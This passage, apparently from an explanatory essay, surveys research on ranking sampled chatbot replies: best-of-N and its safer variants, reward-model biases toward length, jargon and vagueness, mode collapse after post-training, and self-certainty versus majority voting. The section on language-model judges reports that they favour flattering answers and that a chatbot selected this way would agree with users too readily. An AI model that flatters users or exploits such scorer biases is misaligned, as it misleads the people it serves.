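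For example, suppose four replies have scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3. With $\beta = 1$, $\lambda$ is 0.67 and the weights are 0, 0.33, 1.33 and 2.33, so the system sends the top reply about 58% of the time and the second-best about 33%. With $\beta = 0.2$, only the top reply has a positive weight, as in best-of-N.

The method limits how much selection can raise any reply's probability, and this limit depends on $\beta$ rather than on the number of draws. Best-of-N can raise a reply's probability by at most a factor of $N$, so its limit loosens with every extra candidate. In the earlier example, best-of-400 could raise the terrible reply's probability to at most 40%, and it actually raised it to 33%.

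Huang and colleagues used questions with right and wrong answers. For each question, they generated about 20,000 answers and repeatedly took random subsets of them. The table shows results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single draw. Best-of-N chose from 8,192 answers. The smallest reward model had 1.4 billion parameters and the largest about 8 billion.

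| Generator | Smallest: best-of-N | Smallest: cautious | Largest: best-of-N | Largest: cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6% | +0.9% | +13.1% | +12.4% |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1% | +0.3% | +5.9% | +4.8% |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1% | +4.2% | +63.7% | +53.2% |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4% | +5.2% | +30.5% | +29.7% |

With the smallest reward model, the answer ranked highest out of 8,192 was worse than a random one for all four generators. With the largest, best-of-N did well even with so many candidates, and for Mistral-7B it clearly beat the cautious method. On one problem that Huang and colleagues examined in detail, this reward model scored the best correct answers above every incorrect one. When that happens, more candidates can only help. A better reward model seems to matter more here than a more careful selection rule.

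The comparison also favors the cautious method, because Huang and colleagues tuned $\beta$ but kept $N$ at 8,192. They report that best-of-N with a well-chosen $N$ performs about as well as the cautious method. Their only test on open-ended requests, which are closer to conversation, used 128 prompts and a language model as the judge. The results were too noisy to show a difference between the two methods.

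### Average quality and winning comparisons

Sriraman and Block (2026) reach a more favorable conclusion in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. They measure success by win rate, which is how often the chosen reply is truly better than a single draw from the generator, with ties counting as half. They prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen $N$ is optimal by this measure up to a logarithmic factor, so no other method that samples replies and scores them can give a substantially better guarantee.

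This doesn't contradict the 2025 result, because average quality depends on the size of each win and loss, while the win rate only counts them. Suppose a method beats a single draw by 1 point in 95% of conversations and loses by 50 points in the other 5%. Despite its high win rate, its average quality is 1.55 points lower. The examples in which best-of-N does badly on average quality rely on rare replies with extreme values, which have little effect on the win rate.

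The two studies also measure a reward model's error differently. Huang and colleagues use the squared difference between estimated and true quality. Doubling every score changes this error but not which replies best-of-N chooses. Sriraman and Block use the probability that the reward model ranks two random replies in the wrong order. This measure suits a model trained only on comparisons, and they question whether a true numerical quality exists when people only say which reply is better.

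When every answer is either right or wrong, average quality and win rate measure practically the same thing, because no wrong answer is worse than another. Both studies find that well-tuned best-of-N is near-optimal in this case. This also explains why the cautious method had so little advantage over tuned best-of-N in the 2025 experiments.

The win rate seems a reasonable standard for a chatbot if the worst outcome is a dull reply. It is a poor standard if one reply in a thousand could seriously harm someone, because it counts that reply as one ordinary loss.

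In both studies, too many candidates can make the output worse. Sriraman and Block's remedy is simpler than the 2025 one. The system draws $N$ replies and sends a random one from the top-scoring $N/M$, where $M$ is a fixed number. With $M = 20$, it picks at random from the top 20 of 400 replies, or from the top 400 of 8,000. No reply becomes more than about 20 times as likely as it was before selection, however many the system draws. In the example of the terrible reply with the top score, the chance of sending it stays near 2%. The developer still has to choose $M$, and Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-N to remain the dominant method where a growing $N$ isn't a concern.

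### Padding, jargon and vague claims

Many of a reward model's errors are systematic. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five features that reward models might overvalue: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness. For each feature, OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrote an answer to each of 100 questions to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites avoids mistaking the effects of rewriting for those of the feature.

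Four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters scored both versions, and three people judged each pair. On average, the reward models scored the longer version higher 60.1% of the time, while people preferred it 33.7% of the time. The reward models favored the version with jargon 47.5% of the time and people 20.9%, so both preferred the plain version, but the reward models did so only slightly. The human figures come from about 90 pairs each and could be off by 8 to 10 points, but the gaps between people and reward models are much larger than that.

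The reward models also scored the vaguer version higher about 61% of the time, and their rankings conflicted with the human majority on more than half of those pairs. One vague answer listed objectives, data, methods, evaluation and future directions for a research field but gave hardly any detail about any of them. Three of the researchers served as the human judges for vagueness because the questions needed expertise, so this result is somewhat less independent.

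The reward models differed less from people on other features. They preferred list formatting 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did, and chose the more flattering version slightly less often than people did.

People disliked the longer answers in the 2025 rewrites, which added words and little else, whereas the 2020 labelers leaned toward longer summaries, which usually cover more of the post. A reward model trained on ordinary comparisons can easily learn to favor length itself. The 2020 reward model already showed signs of this. When people improved a summary by making it longer, the model scored the improved version higher 89.2% of the time, about as often as people preferred it. When they improved it by making it shorter, the model scored it higher only 66.0% of the time, while people preferred it 76.2% of the time.

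The 2025 models all trained on the same collection of comparisons, so some of their biases may come from that collection. In a sample of these comparisons, when only one of the two answers contained jargon, people chose that answer 54.4% of the time. The reward models seem to have made slight tendencies like this much stronger.

Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced several biases by adding training pairs in which the worse answer had the unwanted feature. Training against three of them at once cut the preference for length from 60.1% to 45.2%, for jargon from 47.5% to about 23%, and for vagueness from 61% to 38.5%. Scores on a general test of reward models fell by only about 0.9%. Even after this training, the models favored length more than people did.

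### Opposite to likelihood on length, closer on vagueness

Ranking by a reward model tends to favor replies that are too long, such as a paragraph where total log-likelihood would pick the too-short "Nice!". The two methods probably also rank jargon differently, since technical terms are rarer than plain words and usually lower a reply's likelihood.

Vagueness is different. A vague answer commits itself to little, so much of it would suit many other questions, which is also what makes a reply generic. Suppose a fourth candidate for the Lisbon message reads "What a wonderful experience! Travel is such a great way to discover new cultures, enjoy local food and make lasting memories." It is long, warm and full of broad claims, so a biased reward model might well rank it first. It would also suit a trip to Oslo. **Replacing likelihood with a reward model can cure short replies without curing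 generic ones.**

Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't measure the likelihood of their vague answers, so we don't know how much the two biases overlap. In the 2020 study, the reward model agreed with likelihood about as often as the labelers did.

| Summaries written by | Reward model agrees with likelihood | Labelers agree with likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-billion model, Reddit posts | 61.5% | 61.9% |
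| 6.7-billion model, Reddit posts | 54.5% | 54.3% |
| The same size, trained on human feedback | 44.7% | 47.3% |
| 6.7-billion model, news articles | 51.0% | 47.6% |

This is fairly good evidence that the reward model didn't favor likelier summaries, even though Stiennon and colleagues had built it from a language model. But the likelier summary was usually the shorter one, so the reward model's bias toward longer summaries could hide a bias toward likely wording. Comparing summaries of equal length would separate the two effects.

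### Language models as judges

Instead of training a reward model, a developer can ask a general language model which of two replies is better. Bharadwaj and colleagues asked three such models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to pick the better of two answers to a question, or to declare a tie.

The judges differed most from people on length and vagueness. They also chose the flattering version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A chatbot that used such a judge to select its replies would probably agree with users too readily, and more candidates would give it more flattering replies to choose from.

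Selection by a language-model judge could still favor likely text if language models prefer text they find probable. The judges' preference for vague and flattering answers fits this idea, since phrases such as "You're absolutely right" are easy to predict. But this is weak evidence, because judges could also have learned the preference from human feedback. GPT-4o was a judge, but the comparisons can't show whether it favors its own style, because it wrote both answers in every pair.

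There is also some evidence that judges don't simply reward predictable text. Most of the judges in Franca and Tong's experiment rated the repeated list of common tokens poorly despite its low perplexity. But the experiment measured perplexity with GPT-2 rather than with the judges themselves, and such a list is much easier to reject than a fluent cliché. A better test would check whether a judge's own log-likelihoods predict its choices after accounting for human preferences and length.

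### The cost of choosing

Best-of-20 generates twenty candidate replies, which takes about twenty times as much computation as generating one. If replies average 200 tokens, the system generates 4,000 tokens and discards 3,800. The reward model must then process the conversation and all twenty candidates. If it is as large as the generator, it needs about as much computation per token, so scoring can roughly double the total.

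When the candidates are generated in parallel, the user waits only for the slowest one and then for the scoring, which is fairly quick because a reward model can process all the tokens of a finished reply at once. Pairwise judges need more calls. A knockout tournament among twenty replies takes 19 comparisons in five rounds, and comparing every pair takes 190.

Choosing a reply block by block can reduce the computation needed. The system generates several candidates for the next block, keeps the best and continues from there. According to Beirami and colleagues, this generally achieves a similar balance between reward and divergence with about a tenth as many candidates. The system could also show each block as soon as it is chosen, so the user wouldn't have to wait for the whole reply.

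Best-of-N avoids retraining the generator. Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days to train their 6.7-billion-parameter summarizer against the reward model. At the same average reward, people rated summaries from that kind of training and from best-of-N about equally, and best-of-N stayed closer to the original model. Both methods needed the reward model, which was trained on comparisons that took labelers thousands of hours.

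Generating twenty candidates for every message may eventually cost a busy chatbot's developers more than training the model once. Developers can also combine selection with training by generating many replies during training, selecting the best with a reward model, and training the generator to write similar ones. Meta did this with Llama 2, and Huang and colleagues describe such methods as widely used in the post-training of leading models. A single reply from the trained model then has some of the benefit of selection, along with any bias in the reward model.

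## Ranking by a modern assistant's own probabilities

Most of the evidence so far comes from models that had learned only to predict text. Today's assistants also go through post-training, which teaches them to follow instructions and write replies that people rate highly. This changes what a reply's likelihood measures and makes an assistant's candidates much more alike, leaving less variety to choose from.

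### What a probability means after post-training

Before post-training, a reply's probability estimates how often people would write it. "Nice!" gets 3% because about 3% of people would say exactly that. Afterwards, the probability also reflects what the training rewarded. Developers often train a model to earn high scores from a reward model, with a penalty for moving away from the original model, called the base model. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, give the ideal result of such training. If $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, then

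$$P_{\text{tuned}}(y \mid x) = \frac{P_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

$Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one and is the same for every reply, so the tuned model's total log-likelihood is the base model's total plus $r/\beta$, minus a constant.

In the Lisbon example, before post-training, the log-probability of "Nice!" is 8.5 higher than that of the question about custard tarts (−3.5 against −12.0). Suppose a reward model gives "Nice!" −0.5 and the question 1.5. Training then raises the question by $2/\beta$ relative to "Nice!". At $\beta = 0.5$ the gain is 4, so "Nice!" still ranks first. At $\beta = 0.1$ the gain is 20, and the question leads by 11.5. A tuned model's likelihood therefore reflects both how common a reply is and how well it scores, and a smaller $\beta$ gives the score more weight.

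A developer who has both models can isolate the reward by subtracting the base model's log-likelihood from the tuned model's. This leaves $r/\beta$ and a constant, so ranking replies by the difference ranks them by reward. The mutual-information score is similar, but it subtracts the reply's likelihood without the message instead of its likelihood before post-training. Real training only approximates the ideal, so the difference is at best a rough estimate of the reward.

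### Preferred replies are often not likelier

Tuned models often give a higher likelihood to the reply people reject than to the one they prefer. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) tested this on common collections of human choices. Most of the leading tuned models ranked the two replies correctly less than 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They also fell well short of the accuracy they would have reached if training had met its objective perfectly.

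The study blames direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains on pairs of replies without a separate reward model. Let $g^+$ be the increase in the preferred reply's log-likelihood since training began, and $g^-$ the increase for the other reply. DPO minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,(g^+ - g^-)\bigr)$$

The loss depends on how much each reply's log-probability has changed since training began, not on which reply is now more likely. Suppose a labeler chose the custard tart question over "Nice!" and $\beta$ is 0.1. The loss starts at 0.69. When the question has gained 5 on "Nice!", the loss is down to 0.47, but "Nice!" still leads by 3.5. When the two are level, the loss has almost halved to 0.36. The loss doesn't drop by any extra amount when the order reverses, so training can lower it substantially and still leave many pairs in the wrong order.

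These pairs come from existing datasets, whereas a chatbot has to rank its own samples. Likelihood also ranks a model's own samples poorly, as it did with the summaries from OpenAI's feedback-trained model.

*A Probability--Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024) goes further, arguing that probability and quality trade off against each other in models tuned on human feedback. Quality here mostly means the reward score. The formula above shows how this can happen if probability means likelihood under the base model. Over a large set of random samples, the average of $\log P_{\text{tuned}}$ settles near a fixed value, just as the share of tails does over many coin tosses. The average base log-likelihood and the average of $r/\beta$ then have a nearly fixed sum, so a set of texts with a higher average for one must have a lower average for the other.

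That applies to averages over whole sets of texts, and it doesn't mean that the likelier of two candidates is usually worse. The study found Simpson's paradox, where a trend within groups reverses when one compares the groups. Together, the two 2024 studies suggest that a tuned model's likelihood is a weak guide to quality, and that lower likelihood doesn't reliably indicate a better text.

### Do raters favor familiar wording?

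Post-training could also make assistants more generic if the people who rate replies prefer familiar text. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this preference typicality bias and relate it to findings in cognitive psychology. They looked for it in datasets of human preferences. According to Skobelev and colleagues, annotators tended to favor answers with a higher likelihood under base models, even among answers matched on correctness.

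Suppose the reward is a reply's true quality plus a bonus of $\alpha \log P_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$ for familiarity. Putting this into the formula for the tuned model gives

$$\log P_{\text{tuned}} = \Bigl(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}\Bigr)\log P_{\text{base}} + \frac{\text{quality}}{\beta} + \text{constant}$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the first term is multiplied by 3. If "Nice!" and "That sounds like so much fun!" are equally good, "Nice!" goes from 3.7 times as likely as the longer reply to 49 times as likely. Their order stays the same, but the longer reply will now seldom appear among the candidates. A small bias in the raters can therefore cause a large loss of variety, even if the reward model predicts their choices perfectly.

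Answers matched on correctness may still differ in other ways. A more likely answer may also be clearer or better organized, and a rater who chooses it for that reason isn't biased toward the familiar. So the finding supports the claim about equal quality but doesn't quite prove it.

Raters can't be the whole cause. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked models to make random choices with stated probabilities, such as 70% A and 30% B. They measured the total variation distance, which is the share of probability that must move to turn the actual distribution into the requested one. For OLMo-2, whose developers released every stage of training, the average distance grew as follows.

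| Stage of OLMo-2 | Distance from the request |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 |
| After imitating example answers | 0.321 |
| After DPO on preferences | 0.411 |
| After reinforcement learning with checkable rewards | 0.442 |

About 40% of the increase came from imitation training, before any training on preferences. A version of Mistral whose developers describe only imitation training also did much worse than its base model (0.45 against 0.20). More training on ordinary text didn't have this effect. Qwen2.5-Coder, made by training the Qwen2.5 base model on trillions more tokens, scored 0.168, compared with 0.203 for the base model and 0.540 for the version trained to follow instructions.

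Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, attribute the loss of variety to the example answers used in post-training, which cover a much narrower range of ideas than the text of the web. They had models write stories and measured how varied the characters, places, genres and other features were. Larger base models wrote more varied stories, but larger tuned models wrote less varied ones. Models that fitted their post-training data more closely showed less variety, and adding more of this data reduced variety further. These results suggest that better models alone will not solve the problem.

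But narrowness isn't inevitable. Skobelev and colleagues measured how often two answers to the same question match, both for models and for people. On survey questions, answers from three of four tuned models matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people's did. On programming problems, some models' answers were more alike than people's and others were more varied. Further training on real human answers moved all four models toward the human level on both tasks.

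### Twenty draws of the same answer

Narrow output matters for ranking because twenty candidates may contain only one or two different answers. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose at random, with every option equally likely, and made each request 200 times at a temperature of 1. The last column shows how many of twenty draws, on average, would differ from the favored answer.

| Request | Favored answer | Share of calls | Other answers in 20 draws |
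|---|---|---|---|
| Whole number from 1 to 10 | 7 | 97% | 0.6 |
| One of five options | A single option | 94.3% | 1.1 |
| Coin toss | Heads | 85% | 3.0 |
| Whole number from 1 to 100 | 42 | 78% | 4.4 |
| Letter of the alphabet | G | 47% | 10.6 |

With the five options, all twenty draws would be identical 31% of the time. When another answer turns up, likelihood ranking discards it, because the favored answer is by definition the likeliest. The effect is clearest with the letters, where a single draw gives something other than G more than half the time, but the likeliest of twenty draws would be G in all but about 3 cases in a million.

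Raising the temperature does not fix this. On some of these tasks, the top option's log-probability exceeded the next one's by 14 or more. Turning a gap of 14 into a 70–30 split would take a temperature of about 16.5 (14 divided by 0.85, the log of 70/30), but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2. When told not to pick 42, the model picked 37 instead in 52% of calls.

These problems persist in newer models. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, report that GPT-5.5 repeatedly named Valparaíso when asked for a random city. They also tested whether likelihood separates usable continuations from broken ones. They took candidate tokens from far down the model's ranking at a given point in a text, had the model complete the text after each one, and used another language model to judge whether the result was valid.

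Good and bad tokens were mixed together well down the probability ranking. Across 14 models, no rank cutoff could keep most of the good tokens without also letting in bad ones, and larger models were only slightly better. Raising the temperature therefore brings in nonsense along with fresh ideas. Likelihood ranking can then remove the nonsense, but it also removes the fresh ideas because they too have low scores.

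### Asking for several answers at once

The remedy in *Verbalized Sampling* is to ask for the alternatives in the prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the example "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities." The model might write joke A with a probability of 0.35, joke B with 0.25, and so on. The system then draws one joke at random, weighted by these probabilities. The model generates the probabilities as part of its text, and they needn't match the token probabilities that likelihood ranking uses.

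Jang and colleagues' results suggest why this could work. When GPT-4o made one choice per call, its average distance from the requested distribution was at least 0.43 under all eight prompts they tried, including prompts that named the bias or explained a sampling algorithm step by step. When it described the distribution in a single call, the distance was 0.03. GPT-4o also came closer to Americans' real answers to opinion surveys when it estimated the distribution of answers (a distance of 0.22) than when it simulated 100 respondents one at a time (0.46).

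But the written probabilities may be unnecessary. In the same experiment, a plain list of sample outcomes came just as close to the target (0.03). *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of prompting for answers, such as asking for one or two at a time, and got the most varied set by asking for all of them at once. Most of the benefit probably comes from having the earlier answers in the model's context, so it can avoid repeating them.

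Liu and colleagues measured the quality of answers as well as their variety. They collected 50 answers to each question, removed duplicates in meaning, added up the quality scores of the rest and divided by the best total possible. On a thousand questions taken from real chatbot conversations, the best of 18 models reached 23.8%. Taking half the answers from a second model raised this only to 25.6%, while picking the best model for each question would have given 33.0%. A reward model supplied the quality scores, so its biases affect these figures.

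Candidates that the model writes as a single list are awkward to rank by likelihood. In a list of jokes, the probability of the fifth depends on the first four, so it can't be compared directly with the first joke's. The system could rescore each joke as a direct reply to the user, but that would tend to favor the joke the assistant would have told anyway, which would defeat the purpose of asking for alternatives.

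### How alike are open-ended replies?

A reply to a remark about Lisbon can take thousands of forms, so two exact duplicates are much less likely than when a model picks a number. The best-known study of repetition in open-ended replies is *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). It used 100 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots and drew 50 replies to each request from each of 25 models. To compare meanings, the researchers converted each reply into a list of numbers and measured how closely the lists pointed in the same direction, where 1 is the closest possible match. For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the average similarity between replies was above 0.8. Replies to unrelated requests scored 0.1 to 0.2.

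Different models also gave similar answers. Two versions of Qwen produced the same motto for a social media page, and DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o shared several phrases in an advertisement for iPhone cases. Most models compared time to a river when asked for a metaphor about it.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that unrelated requests are too easy a comparison. Any two replies about time share a subject and a format, so they are similar even if they express different ideas. Pairs that answered the same request with different ideas had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% were above 0.8. The original study's pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often. Some convergence therefore remains, but much less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggested.

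The metaphors are easier to interpret, because one can count the ideas directly. In Schaeffer and colleagues' own sample from 15 models, 80.5% of replies compared time to a river. Among replies from 43 of the original study's models, 90.2% did. Neither study has a human sample for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a few answers from crowd workers but left them out, because they suspected that language models had written most of them. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a human sample might be nearly as repetitive.

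If 80.5% of the metaphors involve a river, about four in twenty draws would not. That is more variety than with the numbers from 1 to 10, but most of the ranking would still be between river metaphors. A perfect quality scorer would pick one of the other four if it were the best of the twenty. Ranking by likelihood would more often pick a river metaphor, though not always, because when a popular idea is split among many wordings, the single most likely string may express a different idea.

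Better prompts can help a little. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five reworded prompts, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. With the two strongest, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the replies they could classify. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to about 4.0, but that could easily be chance.

### Perplexity against human ratings

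Jiang and colleagues also compared several kinds of score with human judgment. They chose 15 replies to each of 50 requests and had 25 people rate every reply from 1 to 5. They then calculated rank correlations between each reply's average rating and its scores from 56 language models, six reward models and several language-model judges. The language-model scores came from the perplexity of the reply given the request. The second column below excludes replies with unusually high or low ratings, leaving those of similar quality.

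| Score | All replies | Similar quality |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Perplexity, Command R+ | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Best reward model (Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters) | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Worst reward model (Nemotron, 70 billion) | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4o as a judge of overall quality | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o as a judge of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness | 0.33 | 0.18 |

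Perplexity does surprisingly well here. Its correlations ranged only from about 0.32 to 0.38 across models, while the reward models ranged from almost useless to clearly better than perplexity. A developer who replaced perplexity with a poorly chosen reward model could easily get a worse guide to what people like.

However, these correlations pool replies to all 50 requests. If some requests tend to receive both predictable and well-liked replies, perplexity will correlate with the ratings without helping anyone choose between two replies to the same request. Zenn and Geiping found this pattern with correctness, where likelihood was better at predicting which questions a model could answer than which of its answers was right. A separate correlation for each request would be a much better test of ranking.

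All the scores did worse on replies of similar quality. Part of that drop is automatic, because removing the extreme ratings shrinks a correlation. But comparing similar replies is fairly close to what a modern chatbot would have to do, since its candidates are seldom terrible. The scores also did worse where people disagreed, since a single score can't match both the high and the low ratings of a reply. For the 16% of replies with the most divided ratings, the correlation for Qwen2.5-72B fell from 0.38 to 0.15.

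### Self-certainty

Questions with one right answer are a very different case, and a model's own probabilities are more useful there. Majority voting, also called self-consistency, draws many worked solutions and returns the most frequent final answer. It ignores likelihood altogether. Kang and colleagues proposed a score called self-certainty, which uses the probabilities of all the tokens the model could have written at each step, not just the one it drew. For a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and a reply of $n$ tokens, it is

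$$-\frac{1}{nV}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{V} \log\bigl(V \cdot p(j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})\bigr)$$

This is the average divergence between a uniform distribution over the vocabulary and the model's predictions. It is zero if every token is equally likely and grows as the model gives some tokens probabilities near zero. An example with a four-token vocabulary shows how it differs from ordinary likelihood.

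| Probabilities of the four tokens | Self-certainty | Log-probability of the top token |
|---|---|---|
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 2.08 | −0.03 |
| 50%, 49%, 0.5%, 0.5% | 1.61 | −0.69 |
| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.43 | −0.36 |

Self-certainty puts the second row far above the third, reversing their order under likelihood. Having two good options at a step lowers self-certainty only slightly, as long as the model gives the other options almost no probability. The score for a step doesn't depend on which token the model drew there, so an unusual word lowers self-certainty only if it makes the following steps harder to predict.

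Kang and colleagues tested this on mathematics and code with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On a recent set of mathematics problems, self-certainty kept improving up to 64 samples, while perplexity and the other measures leveled off or got worse after 16. Perplexity was especially bad at rejecting solutions that never reached an answer, often because the text had started to repeat. The likelihood trap thus also appears in a tuned model on a task with definite answers.

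Voting was better still. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the smaller and larger number of samples in each cell.

| Test (samples) | First usable answer | Self-certainty | Majority vote | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench mathematics (8, 32) | 17.7, 17.7 | 20.9, 22.0 | 22.5, 26.3 | 23.2, 26.7 |
| GSM8K school problems (8, 64) | 82.1, 82.1 | 87.3, 88.9 | 89.4, 91.0 | 89.5, 91.0 |
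| MATH competition problems (8, 64) | 49.1, 49.1 | 54.6, 56.7 | 58.6, 63.4 | 58.9, 64.1 |
| Predicting the output of code (8, 64) | 42.9, 42.9 | 45.4, 45.8 | 47.6, 50.4 | 47.9, 50.9 |

Selecting answers by self-certainty did better than taking a single answer but worse than majority voting in every comparison. On MATH, increasing the number of samples from 8 to 64 raised the score by 4.8 points for majority voting but only 2.1 for self-certainty.

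The weighted vote combines the two. It ranks the $N$ solutions by self-certainty and gives the answer of the solution at rank $k$ $(N-k+1)^p$ votes. Suppose the top-ranked of five solutions has the answer 7, the second and third have 12, and the last two have other answers. At $p = 1$, 12 wins by seven votes to five. At $p = 2$, the two answers tie at 25 votes, and at higher values of $p$, 7 wins. The table uses $p = 1.2$, which improved on plain voting by less than a point in most cases.

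Kang and colleagues also tried choosing the answer whose solutions had the highest average self-certainty, regardless of how many solutions reached it. On MATH, this method's accuracy fell from 46.9% with 8 samples to 32.9% with 64, well below that of a single answer. A larger sample contains more odd answers that occur only once, so it is more likely that one of them has a very high score.

### Learning to rank the sampled answers

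Majority voting fails when the right answer is on the list but isn't the most common. Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, trained a small ranker for such cases. It looks at five features of each answer:

- its length
- its number of votes relative to the leading answer
- how close its meaning is to the center of all the answers
- whether any step in the reasoning behind it drifts off course
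- how many intermediate steps its different solutions share

The five features compare each answer with the rest of the list, and none of them is the answer's likelihood. A reward model, by contrast, usually scores each reply by itself. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about obscure subjects, the ranker needed only 18 samples to beat majority voting with 99. When both used 99 samples, the ranker's accuracy was higher by a relative 6.8% on PopQA, 8.0% on questions that combine several facts, and 3.6% on mathematics. The ranker must be trained on questions with known answers, which a developer can easily get for trivia but not for small talk.

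### Why agreement works for sums but not for small talk

Agreement among answers is evidence of correctness because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. Suppose a model solves a problem correctly 40% of the time and otherwise gives one of twelve wrong answers, each 5% of the time. A single draw is wrong more often than right, but the most common answer among twenty draws will nearly always be correct. If the model is still correct 40% of the time but makes one particular mistake 45% of the time, more draws make the vote more likely to pick that mistake. Voting works well on these tests because the first situation is more common.

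Voting also avoids the problem that the same meaning can be worded in many ways. Hundreds of different solutions can end in "12", and a vote counts them all together. This needs no extra model, since anyone can check whether two final answers match.

A chatbot could do something similar by grouping replies with the same meaning. Suppose that 40% of an assistant's replies to the Lisbon message say that the trip sounds fun, 6% ask about the food, and the rest divide among dozens of other reactions. A vote would choose "sounds fun" almost every time. That is the assistant's most common reaction, but the others aren't mistakes, and being common doesn't make it the best.

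Confidence has the same limitation. When many numbers seem possible at a step in a calculation, something has often gone wrong. In a question about custard tarts, the model's probability may be spread over many next words only because the user could equally well have enjoyed the sardines, the trams or the view from the castle. Kang and colleagues did find that self-certainty helped with writing code, where voting is impossible because no two programs are identical. But tests can still show whether a program works, and no such test exists for a remark about someone's holiday.
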